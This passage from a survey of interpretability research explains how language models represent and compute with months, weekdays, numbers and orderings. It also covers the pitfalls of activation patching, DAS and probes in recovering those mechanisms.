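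Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS at 18,221 places inside six small models. With its usual training objective, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of them. Just before the output, its effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state, it typically came within 3 per cent of that effect, so most of the excess was due to the usual objective.

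They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside the effect of each trained direction. If patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along a trained direction changes the answer, the result isn't evidence that the model uses that location. Whole-state patching measures what the model produces by itself, but it doesn't settle whether to call the trained direction's effect an illusion.

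This problem is less of a concern for the subspace in Llama 3.1 70B and the curve of weekdays, because the researchers found both from the hidden states without training either to change the answer. Xu and colleagues' recovery figures would still be easier to interpret alongside figures for the whole hidden state.

A patched state can look normal even when the intervention works through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so they could tell which interventions relied on them. They then tried to identify the successful interventions that worked through a planted pathway by measuring how far each patched state was from the nearest normal state. On a task about "he" and "she", this did worse than chance in every model, because the interventions that used a planted pathway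 tended to stay closer to normal states than the other successful ones. Staying on a curve of natural states, as Wurgaft and colleagues do, therefore doesn't guarantee that an intervention avoids hidden pathways.

Liu and Chen had more success looking at later neurons. They limited each one to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

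In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. When the researchers barred DAS from the main directions that Qwen2.5 7B normally uses, the figure was about 30 per cent for one task, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. Such dormant pathways therefore seem rare in ordinary use of these methods, but a search may find one if it can't use the model's normal directions.

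## Calendar and number tasks, where the map and the algorithm differ

Llama 3.1 8B places the months on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding numbers. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than starting at August and moving halfway round the circle.

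### Errors that a circle would not predict

The researchers asked Llama about months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles. A question wraps around when the sum passes the end of the cycle, as in "three months after November", where 11 + 3 = 14. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last two columns cover all offsets.

| Task | Offsets up to one cycle | All offsets | No wrap-around | Wrap-around |
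|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82 | 65 | 100 | 55 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 71 | 95 | 65 |
| Hours | 97 | 71 | 100 | 61 |

On a circle, adding four months to November should be no harder than adding four months to January, because both are a third of a turn. But Llama gets questions that wrap around wrong much more often. Large offsets explain only some of these errors. Even with offsets of at most twelve months, its accuracy on month questions that wrap around is about 67 per cent, judging by the figures.

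The model therefore seems to treat January as a start and December as an end. But the errors alone don't show which algorithm it uses, because a model that counted through a list of months could make similar errors.

### Finding the layer that adds

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the model combines the month and the offset. They trained separate subspaces for the starting point, the offset and the answer, all at the last token of the prompt.

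Patching shows that much of the calculation happens in the MLP of layer 18. Patching the starting point or the offset just before this MLP gave the expected answer in 93 to 99 per cent of tests on the three calendar tasks. Just after it, the success rate for patching the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower. Patching the answer now worked in 85 per cent of tests for months, 94 per cent for hours and 98 per cent for weekdays.

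Trained directions can exaggerate an effect, but patching the whole hidden state locates the effect in the same place. For weekdays, copying the whole state at the last token transferred the offset in 81 per cent of cases at layer 15, and copying it from about layer 18 onwards transferred the answer.

The researchers then looked for a circle of answers at the last token. They kept the five directions with the most variance and trained probes to read a position on a circle from them. Such probes detected the circle of starting months across the layers at the month's own token, but they did not reliably detect a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The probes could have missed a circle outside those five directions, so this result alone doesn't rule out a calculation on the circle.

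### Moving sums between tasks

Feucht and colleagues found stronger evidence by patching states from month questions into prompts of the form "a+b=". On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 are the same point, but a model that adds has to distinguish them. After a patch from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8. Two questions whose answer was March led to different numbers when one summed to 3 and the other to 15.

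At layer 18, the expected number appeared in over 60 per cent of cases, counting an "echo" in which the model answered 114 instead of 14. The patches never made the model name a month.

Patches in the other direction also worked. Copying the state from "6+8=" into a month question led the model to answer February, about as reliably as it answers such questions without a patch. The researchers had trained each subspace on a single task, so the training did not reward transfer between tasks.

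The patches also help explain the wrap-around errors. When Llama got a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching into an addition prompt revealed the right sum 63 per cent of the time. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

### Circles for numbers

Llama represents a sum s as a position on each of several circles with different periods. On a circle with period T, the angle is 360° × s/T, so two numbers that differ by T have the same angle. The table compares three sums on four of these circles and on a circle of months.

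| Sum | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Months (period 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° | 60° |
| 4 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° | 120° |
| 14 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° | 60° |

The circle of months gives 2 and 14 the same angle because both stand for February. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 give 4 and 14 the same angle because both end in 4, but the circle with period 20 separates them.

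Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition to read Fourier features, the sines and cosines of these angles. Periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 worked best. They then applied the same probes to the month, weekday and hour questions and found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

The Fourier features influence the model's answer but don't fully control it. Changing the angles to those of a new sum moved the answers, on average, towards the matching month, day or hour. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and the method largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January".

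Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18's MLP, write strongly to the subspace that holds the answers to addition problems. All the neurons that matter for calendar questions are among these 28, except one that matters for hours. The next table shows accuracy, in per cent, when the researchers set neurons in this MLP to zero. The calendar tasks use offsets of up to one cycle, and the paper's baselines for these tests differ slightly from those above.

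| Task | No change | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

Each neuron responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the same period. Adding angles requires multiplication, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Neurons in this MLP can multiply because each one's activation is the product of two readings of the hidden state. In about 17 of the 28, one reading depends mainly on the starting point and the other on the offset. For example, one neuron with period 5 multiplies a reading that responds to starting hours divisible by five by one that responds to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. Together, the neurons for each period produce a vector that points at roughly the correct angle.

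So Llama calculates with circles that represent numbers rather than months. A researcher who mapped only the months would have found a real circle but inferred the wrong algorithm from it.

The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how the model converts 14 to February. It's also unclear how the model numbers weekdays. Patching weekday questions into addition gave sums consistent with Monday being 5, whereas steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues are confident that the 28 neurons matter for weekdays but don't claim to understand the numbering.

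### What the circle of months does

Wurgaft and colleagues nevertheless changed Llama's answers by steering along the circles of weekdays and months. They steered at layer 28, well after Llama does the addition in layer 18 and a circle of answers appears in layers 22 to 25.

The two findings are compatible if the model adds first, places the result on a circle, and reads the answer from the circle in its last layers. The circle would then carry the answer without performing the calculation. Neither study tests this interpretation directly, and Wurgaft and colleagues note that they manipulated the model's outputs, not intermediate steps. One test would be to change the sum at layer 18 and check whether the state at layer 28 moves to the matching point on the circle.

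Steering also has different effects in early and late layers. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the hidden state of the weekday token around the circle at a constant speed. At layer 2, the model's predictions changed little near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28, they changed more smoothly.

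The researchers also tested whether positions between days on the circle represent anything. If the circle worked like a clock, late Monday should be close to Tuesday. But mentioning a time moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it equally far in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

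Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than points on a continuous ring. This is consistent with an algorithm that looks up a number for each day and then adds, but also with other algorithms. Because weekdays are themselves discrete, the result may not hold for a continuous quantity such as colour.

### Tidy structure with no effect

A model can also organise its hidden states by a quantity it doesn't use. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, used prompts that described a conference "between January 13 and March 13" and continued, "This is the same time as between May 13 and". To get the answer, July, the model has to infer the interval between the first two months and add it to the third.

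The researchers split the hidden state at the last token into parts that depend on each month, on each pair of months, and on all three together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the part for each pair was strongly organised by the difference between its two months, but only the first pair's difference is needed for the answer. Removing the first pair's part around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy, while removing either of the other pairs' parts had little effect. Control experiments suggest that organisation by difference can arise simply because two months occur together.

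The part that depends on all three months became organised by the answer at layers 17 to 18, earlier than Feucht and colleagues' probes found a circle of answers. The tasks differ, and removing the other parts may expose structure that a probe restricted to five directions would miss, so it is uncertain exactly when a circle of answers first forms. However, an early circle would not explain why patches from layer 18 distinguish sums of 3 and 15.

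### Comparing two numbers

Language models also arrange numbers along curves. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the assistant version of Qwen2.5 7B uses such a curve to find the larger of two numbers. The prompts ended with text like "The maximum of 60 and 10 is".

One straight direction for each number was enough to change the model's answer. In layer 14, an attention head copies the first number to the position of the second. The part of the hidden state that matters for the comparison is then

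x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ turn each number into a position along its direction.

Suppose v₁ is (1, 0), v₂ is (0, 1), and both functions divide by 100. The pair 60 and 10 becomes (0.6, 0.1), and the pair 10 and 60 becomes (0.1, 0.6). These points lie on opposite sides of the diagonal, the straight line that separates pairs whose first number is larger from pairs whose second number is larger.

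The model makes the comparison in two stages. Six neurons in layer 14 handle limited ranges of numbers, and six in layer 15 combine their results into an overall comparison. Holding these 12 neurons at their original values greatly weakened the effect of patching the two directions.

Patching also showed that later layers receive the result of the comparison, not the larger number itself. When the researchers patched from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the later layers received "the first number is larger", so the model answered 3.

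These experiments show that the straight directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that the model needs them, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. The rest of the curve could also contribute to the answer. The numbers in each pair differed by at least 10 and began with different digits, so the model may compare numbers such as 41 and 47 differently.

### Separating order from identity

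If a straight direction is enough to compare numbers, the rest of the curve may serve another purpose. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) explored this in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* with a tiny attention model. It reads 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and reports the largest so far at each step. It isn't a language model, but it is simple enough to analyse mathematically.

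The model has to direct its attention to the largest number and then name that number. For the comparison, the most economical arrangement puts every vector on a single ray from the origin, with larger numbers farther out. Number i then has the vector aᵢp, where p is the direction of the ray and aᵢ is a positive length. To name a number, the model gives each candidate j the score

aᵢ (p · Uⱼ)

where Uⱼ is the candidate's output vector. Changing i multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so the same candidate always wins. The model therefore needs something beyond the ray to tell the numbers apart.

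After training, the model's representations of the numbers formed a curve stretched along one main direction, which accounted for 70 per cent of the variance and tracked the numbers' order. The researchers patched this "order" part and the remaining "identity" part separately.

Suppose the sequence is 300, 500, 400, 600, and they replace part of the vector for 500 with the same part of the vector for 700. If order and identity were completely separate, the model would report:

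| Part replaced | Largest number so far |
|---|---|
| None | 300, 500, 500, 600 |
| Order | 300, 500, 500, 500 |
| Identity | 300, 700, 700, 600 |
| Both | 300, 700, 700, 700 |

When the second number, 500, is given the order part of 700, the model ranks it above 600 but still outputs 500 when naming it. If it is given the identity part of 700 instead, the model outputs 700 but ranks the number below 600.

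Replacing the order part had the expected effect on which number won at 40 per cent of the relevant positions, and changed the number's name at under 1 per cent. Replacing the identity part changed the name at 92 per cent and the winner at under 3 per cent. The two parts clearly have different effects, but replacing the order part often failed to change the winner, especially when the numbers were close together.

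A probe could read the numbers' values from their vectors with an R² of 0.98, but the probe's direction had a cosine of only 0.22 with the order direction, so it was more than 75 degrees away from the direction the model uses to compare numbers.

The dominant order direction disappeared when the researchers replaced dot-product attention with attention based on distance. The arrangement of the numbers therefore depends on both the task and the operations available to the network.

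### Where one-digit numbers end

The layer with the clearest map may also be the wrong place to intervene. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, examined whether models separate numbers with different numbers of digits, using this formula:

distance(x, y) = |log x − log y| + b

where b is 1 if x and y have different numbers of digits, and 0 otherwise. The logarithms of 8 and 10 are as far apart as those of 12 and 15, at 0.22, but the formula adds 1 to the distance between 8 and 10.

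In six models, this formula matched the distances between hidden states better than logarithms alone at every layer in the main analysis. Rank correlation improved by 0.02 to 0.09 around the boundary at 10 and by 0.16 to 0.48 around the boundary at 100. A made-up boundary at 15 gave no improvement. Of the five assistant models, only Gemma and Qwen could even roughly sort numbers by digit count when asked.

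Cacioli then intervened in one model, the assistant version of Llama 3 8B, while it judged which of two numbers was larger. Cacioli used a probe to find the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, then pushed the hidden states along it. The model already answered nearly every question correctly, so Cacioli looked at the change in its confidence, measured as the gap between the two options' logits.

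| Layer | Change in confidence | Change from random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The geometry was clearest in the middle-to-late layers, but the intervention had its largest effect at layer 5, where it was about 35 times as large as at layer 16. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the most interpretable geometry is not the one that performs the computation.

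But the comparison between layers may be unfair. The probe's weights determined the size of each push, and those weights are usually smaller in later layers because hidden states tend to be larger there. Random pushes also had less effect in those layers. The raw change at layer 23, near the peak of the geometry, was less than a tenth of that at layer 5, but the ratio in the last column was about half as large. A better test would move each state by the actual distance between one-digit and two-digit numbers at that layer.

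### Counting characters with a curve

In other tasks, models do use the shape of a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are in the current line and calculate whether the next word will fit. Because tokens vary in length, it has to add up their lengths.

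The character count lies on a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. Attention heads twist this curve to compare the count with the width of the line. In a simplified version, the count and the width are both points on a circle, at 3 degrees per character. If a head rotates the count by 15 degrees before taking its dot product with the width, the dot product is largest when five characters remain. With a width of 80, for example, the rotation moves a count of 75 from 225 degrees to 240 degrees, the angle for 80. Heads with different rotations can detect other distances from the end of the line.

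This calculation depends on how the counts are arranged, because if they lay at random points on the circle, no single rotation would line up every count with the width five characters larger. Gurnee and colleagues supported their account with interventions and also found strings of characters that disrupt the counting.

The final decision about whether the next word fits again relies on straight directions. The number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. Qwen compares two numbers in much the same way.

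## When reasoning follows the stored map and when it follows the prompt

A language model can tell from its training that windmills are larger than toasters. But suppose a prompt introduces four strangers: Max is shorter than Leo and taller than Owen, and Zoe is shorter than Owen. To decide whether Leo is taller than Zoe, the model must combine these premises. Psychologists call this transitive inference: if A > B and B > C, then A > C.

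Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, argue that people and language models rely on a stored map to answer the first question but not the second.

### Two strategies with opposite errors

In the "geometric" strategy, the model has already learned a position for each item on a scale and simply compares two positions. Suppose a toaster has rank 1 for size, a bicycle rank 2 and a windmill rank 7. If random noise with a standard deviation of σ affects the comparison, then

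P(correct) = Φ(d/σ)

where d is the number of ranks between the items and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. When σ is 3, the model is right 63 per cent of the time about the toaster and the bicycle, and 98 per cent of the time about the toaster and the windmill. Distant items are easier because noise is less likely to reverse their order.

The "algebraic" strategy follows the premises from one item to the next, here from Leo to Max to Owen to Zoe. The researchers assume that the reasoner picks a direction at random and has between one and five steps available. If it reaches the end of the order without meeting the other item, that item must lie in the other direction. If it runs out of steps, it guesses. Therefore

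P(correct) = ½ + ½ × P(steps needed ≤ steps available)

In an order of nine items where questions never involve the two at the ends, the only pair six ranks apart is the second and eighth items. Starting from one of them, the reasoner heads towards the other half the time, which takes six steps, always too many, and otherwise heads away from it and reaches the end of the order in one step. It therefore finishes half its attempts. It gets all of those right and half of the rest, so its accuracy is ½ + ½ × ½, or 75 per cent.

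The same assumptions give these accuracies, in per cent, for every distance:

| Ranks apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading stored positions | 63 | 75 | 84 | 91 | 95 | 98 |
| Chaining premises | 100 | 85 | 83 | 80 | 78 | 75 |

If this account is right, items far apart on a stored map should be easy to compare when the model relies on the map, but items far apart in the new order should be hard to compare when the model has to chain premises.

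### Familiar orders and new ones

Russin and colleagues tested 22 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For familiar items, the models compared countries, US states and cities by population, animals by weight, and countries by area, with no premises in the prompt. For new items, the prompt listed ten premises in scrambled order, which together ranked eleven people by height. The models had to judge whether statements such as "Bob > Mary" were true, and at first they had to answer immediately.

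Four models did no better than chance on the familiar items. In 15 of the other 18, accuracy rose with distance on familiar items and fell with distance on new premises, as predicted. A simpler comparison of the closest and most distant pairs gives a weaker result for new premises, with 15 of all 22 models less accurate on the most distant pairs.

The researchers then let the models reason in writing for up to 1,024 tokens and measured how many tokens each needed to reach 90 per cent of its best accuracy. In 18 of the 19 models with enough data, new premises took more tokens than familiar items, and the number grew with distance.

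Accuracy may fall partly because a question about neighbours in the order only requires the model to find an answer already in the prompt. The written reasoning is better evidence that the models chain inferences. A question about people d ranks apart requires d − 1 inferences, and by 512 tokens the two Qwen models whose reasoning the researchers analysed had written out at least 90 per cent of those inferences at every distance.

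People showed the same pattern. Forty volunteers learned one order of seven pictures, then answered questions about those pictures from memory and about new pictures from clues on the screen. As the distance between pictures in the order increased, accuracy rose for the learned pictures and fell for the new ones. Typical response times for new pictures increased from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the most distant pair, while those for learned pictures stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds.

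### When the premises contradict stored knowledge

A stored order can also interfere with reasoning about a different one. The researchers gave the models premises about familiar items that either matched the real order or reversed it, for example by giving New Mexico more people than Texas. They told the models to rely only on the comparisons given, but immediate answers were still more accurate with matching premises in 81 of the 110 combinations of model and scale. Models with better knowledge of an order tended to do worse when the premises reversed it.

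Accuracy on reversed premises rose with the number of reasoning tokens in 98 of the 110 combinations, and in 89 of them it was at least 10 percentage points higher after 1,024 tokens than when the model answered immediately.

But stored knowledge can also enter the written reasoning. In one example, Qwen2.5 32B had to decide whether New York was larger than Alabama under the reversed order. It built two chains from the premises and joined them with "Texas > Kansas", which is true of the real states but contradicts the prompt. This led it to the wrong answer. A map of stored knowledge may help explain some mistakes in reasoning, even when the model mostly follows the prompt.

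In a second experiment with people, 99 volunteers compared animals by weight using eight statements. One group read true statements and typically responded in 1.9 seconds, which suggests that many of them answered from memory. The other group read statements that put the animals in a scrambled order, and typically took 10.3 seconds. When the scrambled order contradicted the real one, accuracy was 76 per cent for neighbours and between 56 and 61 per cent at every greater distance. Most of the drop was between neighbours and all other pairs, as we would expect if finding a stated answer is much easier than combining several statements.

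### Disabling each strategy

Russin and colleagues tested whether the strategies depend on different parts of a model by intervening on Qwen3 32B while it compared countries, cities and US states by population. They found the direction in the hidden states that best tracked an item's rank, then erased it at every layer wherever an item was mentioned. The model's immediate answers about familiar items became less accurate, but its answers after reasoning did not.

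They also disabled the 32 of the model's 4,096 attention heads that attended most to the relevant premises during reasoning. This had the reverse effect, lowering accuracy after reasoning while hardly changing immediate answers about familiar items. Erasing a random direction or disabling random heads had little effect.

These results are good evidence that the two kinds of answer depend on different information. They are weaker evidence that the model reads its immediate answers from a single scale. If it did, reversing the rank direction should have made it call small states large. The edit did reverse answers in small transformers that the researchers had trained, but in Qwen it only pushed accuracy towards chance. Writing an unrelated order along the direction also had little effect on the answers. Qwen may store the order in several directions, so that the edited one conflicts with the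 rest.

The strategy a small transformer learned depended on its training data. The researchers trained the networks on 100 orders of the same items, with a cue indicating which order applied, and varied how often each order appeared. Networks trained on all the orders equally often became good at chaining new premises but poor at recalling a learned order, and the reverse was true of networks trained almost entirely on one order. Many did well at both when the most common order made up roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the training examples. We should therefore expect a language model to store orders that are consistent across its training text, such as the sizes of animals, but not orders that change from text to text, such as the heights of people called Leo and Max.

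### Redefining the days of the week

A prompt can supply premises and also change the map. Ordinary context shifts the vectors of concepts, and an explicit rule can rearrange them completely.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, gave eight assistant-trained models a "redefined calendar" in which the only valid order began, for example, with Wednesday and then Monday. They asked questions such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?" and took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, about three quarters of the way through the layers. Averaging over 36 questions gave one vector per day. They mean-centred these vectors and used RSA to compare the distances between them with distances around a ring:

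ring distance between positions i and j = min(|i − j|, 7 − |i − j|)

Wednesday and Monday are two steps apart in the usual week but one step in this new order, so the two rings predict different maps. The table gives RSA scores averaged over ten scrambled orders.

| Model | Days: new order | Days: usual order | Months: new order | Months: usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
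| Gemma 4 12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

In the largest models, the new order almost completely replaced the usual one. Qwen 3.5 9B kept the usual order of the days, and Llama 3.1 8B had no clear map of the new order, scoring 0.08 for it. David and Fomin conclude that larger models within each family match the new order better, but this is true only for days in Gemma and months in Qwen. Size is only part of the explanation, because the smallest Gemma followed the new order of days much better than Qwen 3.5 9B did.

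The map also depends on which token the vectors are taken from. At the day's own token, Gemma 4 31B's vectors still had the days in their usual order, and the new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. Someone who took the vectors from the word "Monday", as many studies do, would have concluded that the redefinition had no effect.

The researchers also used prompts that only mentioned a day or included it in a short story, so the model didn't have to prepare an answer about the order. In Gemma 4 31B, the new order still matched better than the usual one, but the gap between the two scores fell from 0.90 to about 0.5.

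### Whether the model uses the new map

David and Fomin used activation patching to test whether the models use the new map. In a question about one day, they replaced the hidden state at that day's token with the state for a different day. In 100 per cent of tests, Gemma 4 31B then named the day after the substituted one. It followed the new order when the prompt had redefined the week and the usual order otherwise.

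This shows that the model applies the order in the prompt to whichever day the patched state represents, but not that it uses the ring. The researchers patched the day's token but made the map from the last token. The prompt also lists which day follows which, so the model could find the day in the list and copy the next item. The researchers acknowledge that the test does not identify which direction in the hidden state carries the effect.

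A model's answers can be inconsistent with its map. Qwen 3.5 9B's map kept the usual order of the days, but after patching at the layer where it worked best, the model named the next day in the new order in 89 per cent of tests. The patch worked only in early layers, where it probably does little more than replace one word with another.

The models' own answers are further evidence that a clear map isn't enough. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B both arranged the days in a fairly clear ring in the new order, but neither could reliably name a day several steps away when answering immediately. Gemma could always name the next day, but its immediate answers to questions of one to six steps were right only 57 per cent of the time. It did nearly perfectly on the same questions about the usual week. When prompted to work one step at a time in the new order, it was right every time. Qwen was right 44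 per cent of the time when answering immediately and 99 per cent when working step by step.

This helps reconcile the study with Russin and colleagues' argument that building a complete map of a new order takes more work than following the few premises a question requires. Capable models seem to build such a map, but they still have to follow the order step by step.

### Maps learned from examples

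In earlier work, the stored map was harder to replace. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*; not the Park and colleagues who studied hierarchies) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long random walk over the grid, so that each word in the sequence was a grid neighbor of the one before it. With enough steps, the model's hidden states for the words formed the same grid. Rings and hexagonal lattices gave similar results.

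The researchers then shuffled the days of the week around a ring and showed the model pairs of days that were neighbours on that ring. With enough examples, the model's predictions came to follow the new ring. But the first two principal components of the hidden states still showed the usual week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. A standard two-dimensional PCA plot would therefore not have shown the structure that the predictions followed, another case in which the directions with the most variance were a poor guide to behaviour.

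David and Fomin suggest that their result differs because they stated a rule instead of giving examples and read the state at the end of the prompt. The choice of model may matter just as much, since Llama 3.1 8B, in which the usual week had persisted, also failed to build a clear map when David and Fomin stated the rule, although they used its assistant version. Testing both kinds of prompt on the same large model would separate these explanations.

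Park and colleagues also found some evidence that models use these maps. For words on a ring, they changed the first two principal components of the current word's hidden state to match those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 61 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent without the change. Changing three components raised this to 77 per cent.

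But a model may be unable to use the same map for a different task. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B on similar lines and grids. The models reliably continued a walk when their answer came directly after it. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, although their hidden states represented the layout at least as well as in the first case.

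In a harder task, the models saw a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40 per cent on a grid of 16 words. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues describe the maps as largely "inert", meaning the models form them but don't use them for the new task.

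Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines but failed on grids, though newer models may do better. The two Gemini models tested solved the grid problems when the prompt described the layout. The tested reasoning models' weights are not public, so it is unclear whether they had formed a map.

### Which map to use

These results support extracting the map under the conditions in which the model will reason. If the task supplies premises or redefines a word, the extraction prompt should do the same. It should still leave out the test question, as in the item-level test described earlier. The researcher should also compare the maps extracted at the concept's own token and at the end of the prompt, since they can differ.

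A map made without this context should work best for quick answers about familiar things, and should predict less when the model reasons from new premises. When the premises reverse a familiar order, the stored map may predict the model's immediate mistakes but not the answers it gives after reasoning.

None of these studies tests the rule directly. Russin and colleagues measured the distance between items in the real order or the order given in the prompt, not in the model's hidden states. They did not check whether a model confuses the particular states that lie close together on its own map. A direct test would make one map without context and another with the premises, then compare how well each predicts the model's errors on new questions, with and without reasoning.

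It is also unclear how to map a model while it reasons. When David and Fomin let models reason freely, they read the hidden states just before the reasoning began. The map could change as the model writes out intermediate conclusions.

### Beyond orders

Prompts can also reshape a map into structures more complex than a simple order. When David and Fomin described the seven weekdays as a family tree, the two largest models arranged them by their depth in the tree instead of in a ring. Trees also formed from unrelated nouns such as "apple" and "river", although the maps captured depth better than the finer relations between branches. When the prompt rearranged nine keys of a keyboard, Qwen 3.5 27B's map had an RSA score of 0.78 with the new layout and 0.09 with the real one. Gemma 4 31B's scores were 0.42 and 0.02.

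Researchers have tested the switch between stored knowledge and premises less widely. The experiments by Russin and colleagues all concern items on a single scale. Russin and colleagues also point to related findings on logical arguments, where both people and language models are influenced by whether a conclusion is believable. A time limit strengthens this bias in people, as we would expect if quick answers rely more on stored knowledge. But the bias can persist when people take their time and reason aloud.

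Reasoning about categories, causes or moral rules may work differently, because it often combines stored knowledge with premises in the same step. For example, the prompt in the earlier whale question includes the rule about the mammals' enzyme but not the fact that whales are mammals. A stored map might still predict a model's errors on such questions after the model reasons at length, because the premises do not replace the knowledge the map represents.
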